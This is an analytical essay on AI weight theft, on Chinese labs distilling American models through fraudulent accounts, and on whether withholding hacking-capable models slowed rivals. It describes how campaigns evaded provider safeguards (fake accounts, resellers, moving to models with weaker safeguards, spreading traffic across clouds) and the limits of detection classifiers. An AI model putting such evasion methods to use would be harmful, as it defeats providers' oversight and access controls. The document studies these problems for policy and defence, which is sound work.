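China steals weights only once in AI 2027, even though OpenBrain builds two more models, Agent-3 and Agent-4, before it reaches level 5. In an online discussion of the scenario, a commenter who had worked on the story said this had been a toss-up and gave two reasons for stopping at one theft. OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another theft harder and, above all, slower to prepare. China was also only two or three months behind by then, so a second theft could gain it no more than that, which was too little to justify the extra cost.

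The argument works well when progress is steady. If a theft takes three months to prepare and carry out and the thief is only two months behind, its own developers will match the target before the copy arrives. The argument works less well in the scenario, where OpenBrain's research multiplier rises from 10 in June 2027 to 25 in August. In those two months, OpenBrain makes as much progress in methods as unaided human researchers would make in 20 to 50 months. A state that understood this might commit large resources to closing a two-month gap.

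Another commenter, who had read the scenario before publication, thought China would probably have stolen a later model as well. The scenario relies heavily on limits to how fast data can leave OpenBrain's data centres, and this commenter had become less confident in those limits because developers were moving towards smaller models with more training after the initial stage. Dean forecast that the leading model's file would grow from 4 terabytes in December 2025 to 10 in April 2027. If the best models turn out much smaller than that, the limits would delay a theft by less time.

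### The forecast and the record so far

Dean's starting assumptions have proved fairly accurate. He assumed China was about six months behind OpenBrain's internal models. The record since 2024 puts Chinese developers about six months behind released models, so the gap to internal models is probably somewhat longer than he assumed. The published estimates of laboratory security also match his table, though these estimates are only informed guesses.

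China has not pooled its AI companies into one national project, which Dean predicted it would start doing around mid-2026. Moonshot and Z.ai released competing open-weight models that June and July. If China's chips remain divided among several companies, a stolen model would have less computing power behind it than DeepCent has in the story, unless the state shared the copy among the companies.

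AI has also advanced more slowly than in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that progress on the measures it had predicted was about 65% of the forecast pace. If that pace continued, the rapid takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. The model that would make a theft decisive will therefore probably arrive later than Dean assumed, which gives companies more time to improve their security.

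Hacking ability is an important exception. *AI 2027 Tracker One Year of Predictions vs Reality*, a forum post from April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own. AI 2027 had predicted this for Agent-2 in early 2027. On a standard programming test, by contrast, the best model in mid-2025 scored 74.5%, below the scenario's prediction of 85%. A model worth stealing for cyberwarfare therefore existed about a year earlier than the scenario predicted, while models that could transform AI research were behind schedule. A thief might now want the weights for cyberwarfare rather than to catch up in AI.

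The scenario's date for the theft has not yet come. The AI Futures Project included the theft again in its January 2026 story *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, in which DeepCent is more than six months behind when China steals Agent-2. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes an unresolved forecast that a closed model's complete weights will be stolen in an AI-led cyberattack in the following year.

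### Stolen weights as research labour

So far, a stolen model has given the thief a temporary advantage. If models can do much of the work of AI research, the thief can also use copies of the stolen model to do the research for the next one and build it.

Situational Awareness describes the largest gain. In its worst case, China steals an automated AI researcher just as AI research begins to accelerate. China could then automate its own research at once, even if it had been far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish". In AI 2027, the same kind of theft leaves China two months behind and moving at half the speed. The two accounts differ over what limits research. Running 100,000 stolen copies would solve a shortage of skilled researchers, but if the main limit is computing power for experiments, the copies spend much of their time waiting for results and the side with more chips pulls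 ahead again. AI 2027 treats computing power as the main limit, so 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, make progress in methods only four times as fast.

A simple calculation shows when research labour starts to matter more than the head start. Let the stolen model make the thief's research *m* times as fast as people working alone, and let the thief's own best model make it *n* times as fast. Over *T* months the theft adds

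(*m* − *n*) × *T*

months of progress in methods, measured at the human pace. With Dean's figures for December 2025, where *m* is 1.3 and *n* is 1.15, five months with the stolen model add about three weeks. With his figures for December 2026 they add two and a half months. If a thief whose own model gave a multiplier of 1.5 got hold of one that gave 5, the same five months would add 17.5. (AI 2027 attributes only about half of ordinary AI progress to better methods and the rest to more computing power, so the effect on overall capability would be roughly half as large.) And if the improved methods produce a better model, *m* itself rises, and the gain compounds. The leader's gain compounds as well, from a stronger model and with more chips.

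The evidence from 2026 on the size of *m* is mixed. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Such rapid growth suggests that models could soon lead most of the work. But Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and it has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

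These two findings are compatible. If 26% of the work took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Models also take some time to finish the tasks they lead, though they presumably help with the tasks that people lead too. Better measurements are hard to find. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noted that individual estimates in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from a 30% speed-up to 700%. The group replied that it badly wanted better data, and that its own estimate for early 2025 had been too high because a study showing that AI had slowed programmers down had not yet come out.

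On this evidence, *m* was probably below 2 in 2026, and the best Chinese models were already providing part of the same help. If so, five months of stolen research labour would have given a thief at most a month or two of progress beyond the head start. That could change within a year if the share of research that models lead keeps growing and progress speeds up with it.

Security has to be in place before that happens. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes that developers prevent the theft of critical AI software, by people or by AI systems, if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible. That condition makes sense only if companies can see the moment coming, because the security takes so long to build. *Situational Awareness* expects the necessary data centres and hardware to take years to develop, and even Dean's crash programme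 takes 12 months. A developer that waits until its models have doubled the pace of research would spend at least the next year unable to secure them against a leading state, while they were far more valuable to a thief than any earlier model.

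## Learning from a model's outputs

Weight security doesn't stop distillation, because a rival can train its own model on the answers that any paying customer receives. If distillation is the main reason Chinese developers stay only about six months behind, American companies could lengthen their lead by restricting who can read their models' answers, but if it is a minor reason, those restrictions would mostly inconvenience paying customers.

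### How distillation works

The rival first assembles prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as thousands of faulty programs to repair. It sends them to the stronger model (the teacher), saves the responses, and discards the ones that are wrong or badly written. It then trains its own model (the student) on the remaining pairs of prompt and response. For each pair, the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce

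−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, yₜ is token number t of the response (a token is a word or part of one), and p is the probability the student gives that token after everything before it. A token to which the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the sum, and one to which it gave 90% adds only 0.1. Reducing the sum makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning, and it works the same way when people write the responses.

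The formula contains the teacher's words but not its weights, so an ordinary customer account is enough for this kind of distillation. An older, narrower kind, which Google researchers published in 2015, trains the student on all the teacher's probabilities, so it usually requires more than a customer account. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in his Interconnects newsletter post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that people now use "distillation" for any training on a stronger model's outputs, and that "synthetic data" would describe the practice better.

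*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that developers can use a teacher model's outputs in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and in later fine-tuning. They can also have the teacher clean data they already own by finding duplicates and subtle errors. The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because it gives the student model a method to imitate. A student that sees only the answer to a geometry problem learns little about solving the next one.

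The teacher can also act as a grader in reinforcement learning. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Almost any model can check simple arithmetic, as CNAS points out, but only a very capable one can judge whether a large program still works after being rewritten in another language. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it can find solutions the teacher never wrote.

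### Which abilities transfer

The Chinese campaigns that Anthropic has described mostly sought programming, data analysis, logical reasoning and the use of software tools. These skills leave a full record in text, and a rival can check many of the results automatically, for instance by running the program. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), its own research found that distillation brings significant gains in these areas with fewer exchanges (a request and the model's response) than the campaigns collected. The research also found that better general reasoning helps with subjects the prompts barely touch, including dangerous work in biology and hacking. Anthropic gives no figures for either finding.

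The student model doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. Training it on useful answers about chemistry doesn't teach it which questions the teacher would have refused, unless its developer adds that training separately.

Distillation also can't reproduce a whole model. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators in April 2026 that a developer can use distillation only as part of a larger training process, to speed up or skip some phases (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The rival still needs a good pre-trained model of its own. It also learns almost nothing about the teacher's architecture, the order of its training or the experiments that failed, so it ends up with a better model but little idea of how to build the next one.

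Benchmark results don't settle which skills Chinese developers gained through distillation. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles, and CNAS considers this consistent with distillation, because technical skills may be easier to extract. But the same pattern would appear if Chinese developers had put their limited resources into skills that customers pay for. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro are also mixed. The model was far behind on abstract puzzles, as the distillation account would predict, but also on a private programming test, and programming is among the skills the distillation campaigns targeted most.

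### Distillation with and without permission

Developers routinely distill models. Google makes its small, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and OpenAI sells customers tools for training custom versions of its models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, pre-trained its Inkling model independently and then used text from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to start the fine-tuning. This was legal because Moonshot publishes its model for others to use.

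American providers forbid customers to train competing models on their closed models' outputs. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese laboratory has to get Claude's answers through resellers or accounts under false names. The training itself is ordinary distillation, and the objection is to how the laboratory got the data.

Which law this breaks is less clear. Ryan Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) that "intellectual property theft" is a doubtful description, because American copyright doesn't cover text without a human author. He thinks trade secret law fits better, and that large networks of fake accounts fall under computer and wire fraud statutes. Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attack" itself. According to bayesiansapien's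 *The Distillation Panic* (2026), which summarises his essay of the same name, he argues that the phrase conflates a technique every laboratory uses with the abuse of accounts, and that this confusion is driving legislation that could hurt American companies building on Chinese models.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic published its first detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. DeepSeek had only about 150,000, but these included requests for step-by-step reasoning and for grades to use in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would be safe under Chinese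 censorship.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller can therefore start learning from a new model almost as soon as it goes on sale.

In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In its September report, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added.

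The September counts come to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover very different lengths of time. Dividing each one by its period changes the picture:

| Developer | February report | September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
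| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – | – |

Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high. If DeepSeek kept up that rate for longer than the 14 days, its true total would be larger.

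Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning and used it to train three generations of Qwen. It also used Claude to help with its AI research, including work on training environments and model architecture. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept the exchanges as training data. Moonshot presented Claude's answers to those customers as Kimi's. One such customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

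In October, the Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington think tank, gave a much lower total of at least 44.8 million exchanges in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The total is lower because it uses only the February and June disclosures. The paper labels the numbers as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

### What the counts leave out

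An exchange can be one line or a hundred pages, so Lambert estimated how much text the 16 million exchanges in the February count contained. CNAS reports his estimate as between 150 and 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in the supervised fine-tuning of R1. CNAS concludes that even a third of the extracted text would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude".

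That overstates it. A third of Lambert's range is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or eight to 21 times R1's dataset. The three companies also didn't take equal shares. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were of average length, they contained between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. On the same assumption, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to between 19 and 51 times that dataset. The February figures suggest that MiniMax distilled on a very large scale and DeepSeek on a modest one.

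The counts also mix several activities. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already extracted. Moonshot used some of its exchanges to serve customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these for training. The counts are also lower limits, because they include only what Anthropic detected on its own model. Nobody can tell from the counts how much useful training data each company got.

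More exchanges don't necessarily make the student proportionally better, either. OpenThoughts 3, an openly published 2025 training set for general reasoning, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, according to the RLHF Book lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*. The number of exchanges in the February total is 13 times that number of prompts, and the September total is about 160 times. If Anthropic is right that fewer exchanges than these are enough for a significant gain, much of the later volume may have added little. Defenders would then have to block most of a campaign to make the student much worse.

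### The government's advisory

The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the strongest claim so far on 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's report. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained by distillation.

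The advisory is less convincing on how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. NSA, CISA and FBI infer its central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS similarly argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for competitive companies to invest so much in something that wasn't worthwhile. But distillation can be worthwhile without being central, because it is cheap. At RAND's 2024 figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, generating Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost between $750,000 and $2 million. Even at ten times that price, a company planning a training run that costs hundreds of millions would find the data worth buying for a fairly small improvement.

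Some of the dates are also odd. The agencies list GPT-5 among the American models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, more than six months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used it for later versions, but it can't have contributed to the original R1, the model that made people take Chinese developers seriously.

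The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had about five or six weeks. That is long enough to improve the final stages of training, but too short for Fable's answers to account for most of what a 2.8-trillion-parameter model can do. The section on Moonshot in Anthropic's report mentions Opus, the older and weaker line, but not Fable.

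### The accusers' interests and the Chinese reply

Anthropic has a lot to gain from these accusations. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connects the dispute to the company's plans to sell shares, since investors will want to know whether rivals can copy its product. Anthropic is also asking the government for help and has long supported controls on chip exports to China. In its February post, it argued that rapid Chinese progress does not show that the controls have failed, because much of that progress came from American models.

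Other companies have made similar complaints. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs. Google has also described such campaigns, without naming the companies behind them. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have invented the problem, though all three companies compete with the ones they accuse. Fedasiuk, who favours sanctions, concedes that the evidence linking campaigns to particular laboratories has come from the victims' own investigations. He wants CAISI or another independent body to be able to check such claims before the government punishes anyone.

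Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, called the advisory's claims groundless and stigmatising and urged Washington to stop making them, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). Her general denial doesn't address the account records that Anthropic claims to have. Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters in February. Some Chinese engineers have been more forthcoming. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that the country's AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

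### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, mainly credits distillation for how closely Chinese models follow American ones. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026), Yusuf Mahmood notes that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. He thinks independent invention explains this less well than a repeating cycle in which a company extracts data from a new American model and releases its own a few months later. He suggests that without distillation, the American lead might be far longer than seven months.

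A steady lag is weak evidence for this, because a follower that relied on published research and was always short of chips could also lag steadily. The lead hasn't been especially steady either. By SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch AI's chart, the American lead fell from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November 2025. Most of the catching up therefore came before or just as the campaigns in the advisory began, in late 2024, and the gap widened over the following year. Earlier, unrecorded distillation could account for some of the catching up, and faster American progress for some of the widening. But the timing doesn't suggest that organised extraction closed the gap.

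Mahmood also points out that DeepSeek's model often identified itself as ChatGPT to users. This suggests that its training data contained a lot of ChatGPT's writing. DeepSeek could have collected that text deliberately, but people had also been posting ChatGPT's answers across the web for two years, and a developer that trains on web pages collects them unintentionally.

Toner accepts that Chinese companies distill American models and benefit from it, but doubts that it is the main reason they keep up. She considers several other factors at least as important, including the ability of Chinese engineers and the theft of research secrets. Fedasiuk reaches a similar view. He writes that DeepSeek's efficiency gains with R1 came mainly from a change in its reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot developed its own method for running many agents together. He expects that ending the distillation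 campaigns would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. Because he wants the laboratories punished, he had reason to present distillation as more important than he did.

How much a laboratory would lose also depends on what other data it has. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that losing access would be a temporary setback for some companies and hurt independent laboratories such as Moonshot more than large technology groups with plenty of data from their own products. That sounds plausible, although Alibaba is one of those large groups and ran the biggest campaign Anthropic has measured. Perhaps Alibaba needed Claude's answers less than Moonshot did but could afford more of them.

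Chinese laboratories could also switch to another teacher model. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that open-weight models have become good enough to serve as teachers, so developers don't need access to Claude or GPT. Open models are also easier to modify. A laboratory that lost access to Claude could still learn from the best Chinese open model without needing fake accounts, although that model would be several months behind Claude. The loss of Claude would matter more over time if the open model had depended on answers from American models. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has acquired an ability, the others can distill it from that developer's published model. Blocking most of the laboratories would then achieve little as long as one got through.

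Researchers could in principle measure how much a Chinese model gains from distillation by training it twice, once with the distilled data and once without. According to CNAS, outsiders can't do this at the frontier because they lack the original model, its private training data and the extracted text, and because the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI has made a smaller comparison using publicly available distilled models and found meaningful improvements on particular benchmarks. This confirms that distillation works, but not how many months of the Chinese lag it removes, because a laboratory without distilled data would spend time and money getting data some other way.

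On balance, Toner's view fits the evidence best. Companies that run campaigns this large clearly benefit from them, but their models also depend on pre-training and research that distillation can't supply. This evidence doesn't support a precise figure in months. If ending distillation lengthened the baseline lag, weight security would also become more valuable, because stealing a model would save a thief more time if it could no longer partly copy that model through an account.

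### Countermeasures and their costs

Developers can give distillers less to learn from. Most leading American developers hide their models' full reasoning, and Claude now shows a summary instead. Anthropic says this makes the transcripts less useful for training, but it also makes them less useful to customers trying to find out why Claude made a mistake. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began preventing new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation that Claude has reasoned about. Some legitimate programs make such edits, for example to remove old material and save money, and new customers will have to design around the restriction.

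Anthropic can require identity checks when it sees signs of resale or of access from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans users who fail them. It also uses programs called classifiers to look for the patterns of a distillation campaign across many accounts. But a campaign's requests can look ordinary one at a time, and distillers are a small minority of users, so even an accurate classifier can flag many honest customers. If a provider had ten million honest accounts and 25,000 fraudulent ones, a classifier that caught 99% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flagged one honest account in a thousand would flag 24,750 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones. Almost three in ten of the flagged accounts would be innocent. Toner warns that strict measures are likely to obstruct normal business in this way.

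The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This might work better than a ban, since a banned distiller knows it has to open new accounts. But an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why, and a company that sells reliable software would have trouble explaining that to its other customers.

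Providers could catch more distillation campaigns by comparing the activity they see, because a distiller can spread its requests over several companies and cloud services so that each sees only a fragment. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their clouds, and the developer may see little or none of those customers' activity. CNAS notes that Amazon promises not to share customers' inputs or outputs with the developers of the models it hosts. Businesses choose such services partly for that privacy, so sharing more would make Amazon's service less attractive. The cloud companies also have less reason than the developers to act against distillation, because they earn money from hosting many models, including those of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

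There is some evidence that safeguards on the model itself can push distillers away. Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable before releasing its GLM-5.3 model. Anthropic's safeguards made the results so poor that Z.ai switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. This better protected Fable's hacking skills, but Z.ai still had a strong model to distill. If only one company tightens its safeguards, distillers can go to its competitors. Bans have had a similar problem. When Anthropic closed one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group.

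This is why Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can win by blocking access. The government could also punish foreign companies that extract American models' abilities. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in April 2026 would direct it to identify and punish them. Fedasiuk proposes sanctions that cut offenders off from American cloud services and Western business customers, and thinks they would shrink the extraction campaigns but not end them. Sanctions also can't remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

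A developer can prevent distillation completely by keeping a model for its own use, but it then gives up sales revenue that it may need to pay for the next model. Releasing the model to a few approved customers is a compromise, but each additional customer gives a rival another possible way to obtain the model's answers.

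## Capabilities withheld from the market as a test

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model that was unusually good at hacking and withheld that ability from ordinary customers. Chinese developers could still collect the companies' model outputs on programming or mathematics, but they could not freely collect working attacks on software. If access to outputs is a large part of why Chinese developers stay so close behind, they should have taken longer to match the models' hacking ability than their other abilities.

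This is a loose test, because the companies held back their newest and most dangerous ability, which rivals might have been slow to match anyway.

### The two restrictions

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and other organisations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. An Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. According to the post, the limited release gave defenders a head start, which they used to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

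An attacker needs to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to make the machine do something its owner never allowed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as separate skills. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and Mythos Preview helped the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library, find only one minor flaw. Mythos Preview's advance was in writing exploits. It was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13) on an index of about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was about three months ahead.

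OpenAI announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework, and that only a small group of testers would get the full ability. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Astra is too recent to provide much evidence about lags, so the test depends mainly on Mythos Preview.

### Lags behind models on general sale

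Most published estimates of the cyber lag compare Chinese models with American ones that anyone could buy. These estimates are a useful baseline for the period before the restrictions.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a set of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to chain many steps into a complete attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The first four rows below come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the last row is CAISI's finding from July.

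| Test | Chinese model | Comparable American model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 |
| CAISI cyber score | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |

AISI summarizes this as four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, got 5.7 months with a different method, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

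None of this suggests that Chinese developers found it especially hard to catch up in hacking. CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with a December model overall but with a February model in cyber, so it lagged about two months less in cyber. The gap AISI measured also narrowed as the distillation campaigns grew. That fits the view that outputs help rivals catch up, but better Chinese research would also have narrowed the gap.

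The lag was longer on the range than on the narrow tasks. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, links this to the idea that open models can look strong yet generalise less well than closed ones. AISI is more cautious, since it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. It also warns that these results don't predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

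### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the release of Mythos Preview. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its main test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

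Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. It achieved code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the American models achieved it on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the range once in ten attempts, and the two best American models finished it six and seven times.

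The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Michael Kratsios, the American government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so a dataset made from Claude's answers would contain few responses to them. A model trained on it could do well on general benchmarks and badly at writing exploits, as Kimi K3 did.

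But Kimi K3 was proportionally almost as far behind on the hardest FrontierMath problems, and nobody had withheld mathematical capabilities from the market. A general weakness on very difficult problems would explain both results.

The American average also makes Kimi K3 look further behind than it was. Earlier in July, CAISI had scored GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 38.1% on ExploitBench, with their outer filters switched off. GLM-5.2's score differed by only three points between the two assessments, so their results are probably roughly comparable. Kimi K3 was therefore six to nine points behind these two models, which were released that spring, and only the very best models were much further ahead.

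A test after 100 days can show only that the lag was longer than 100 days. Chinese developers usually take about six months to match an American model, so even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone, Kimi K3 would probably have fallen short of it.

### GLM-5.3

A better test came on 14 August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety and security controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

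Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model it had withheld. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. On this measure, Z.ai matched the withheld capability in a little over four months, well before Sentinel's average forecast of mid-December.

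Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may want people to see Z.ai's open model, GLM-5.3, as dangerous. But outside evidence confirms the ability. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per exploit.

GLM-5.3 does less well on Epoch AI's broader cyber index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April) and below Mythos Preview (165). On this index, no open model had fully matched Mythos Preview by October, six months after its release, although some of the scores come from only a few tests. By then the leading American models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171.

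When Fable's safeguards spoiled Z.ai's attempt to distill its hacking skills, Z.ai switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Yet on 100 tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark, according to Kumari, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four, while Opus 4.6 did so in none. Z.ai can't have got that ability just by copying Opus 4.6's successes. The ability may have come from the other American model, or from Z.ai's own training, since *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company scaled up the fine-tuning recipe it had used for GLM-5.2. Either way, blocking Fable's outputs did not prevent Z.ai from coming close to Mythos Preview within months.

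### Whether the cyber lag is really longer

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag than the four months Epoch AI found for general capability. Much of the difference probably comes from how Epoch AI counted.

The cyber figure measures the lag up to October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. Mythos Preview had passed GLM-5.3's score on 7 April, so the lag was just over four months when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and more than six by mid-October. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows the same effect in general capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed.

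The four-month figure also came from Epoch AI's lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. The cyber comparison appears to use the scores directly, so it is fairer to compare it with the six months from the stricter rule, which leaves a difference of a month at most. Open models were also about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly, a skill no company was withholding from the market.

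Even a real difference could have causes other than blocked outputs. Z.ai may have cared less about hacking at first. It published no cyber scores of its own for GLM-5.2 in June, but in August it advertised GLM-5.3 as the best model on CyberGym, a benchmark of software flaws. Moonshot may have had other priorities when it trained Kimi K3. Size alone doesn't determine hacking ability. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, about a quarter of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, and still wrote complete exploits a month after Kimi K3 had failed to write any, though the comparison is rough because different testers ran the two sets of tests.

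Having less computing power for training could also hold Chinese developers back, particularly on difficult skills that a model learns through many long attempts. Comparing models' parameter counts can't show whether it does, because a smaller model may have had more training in the relevant skill.

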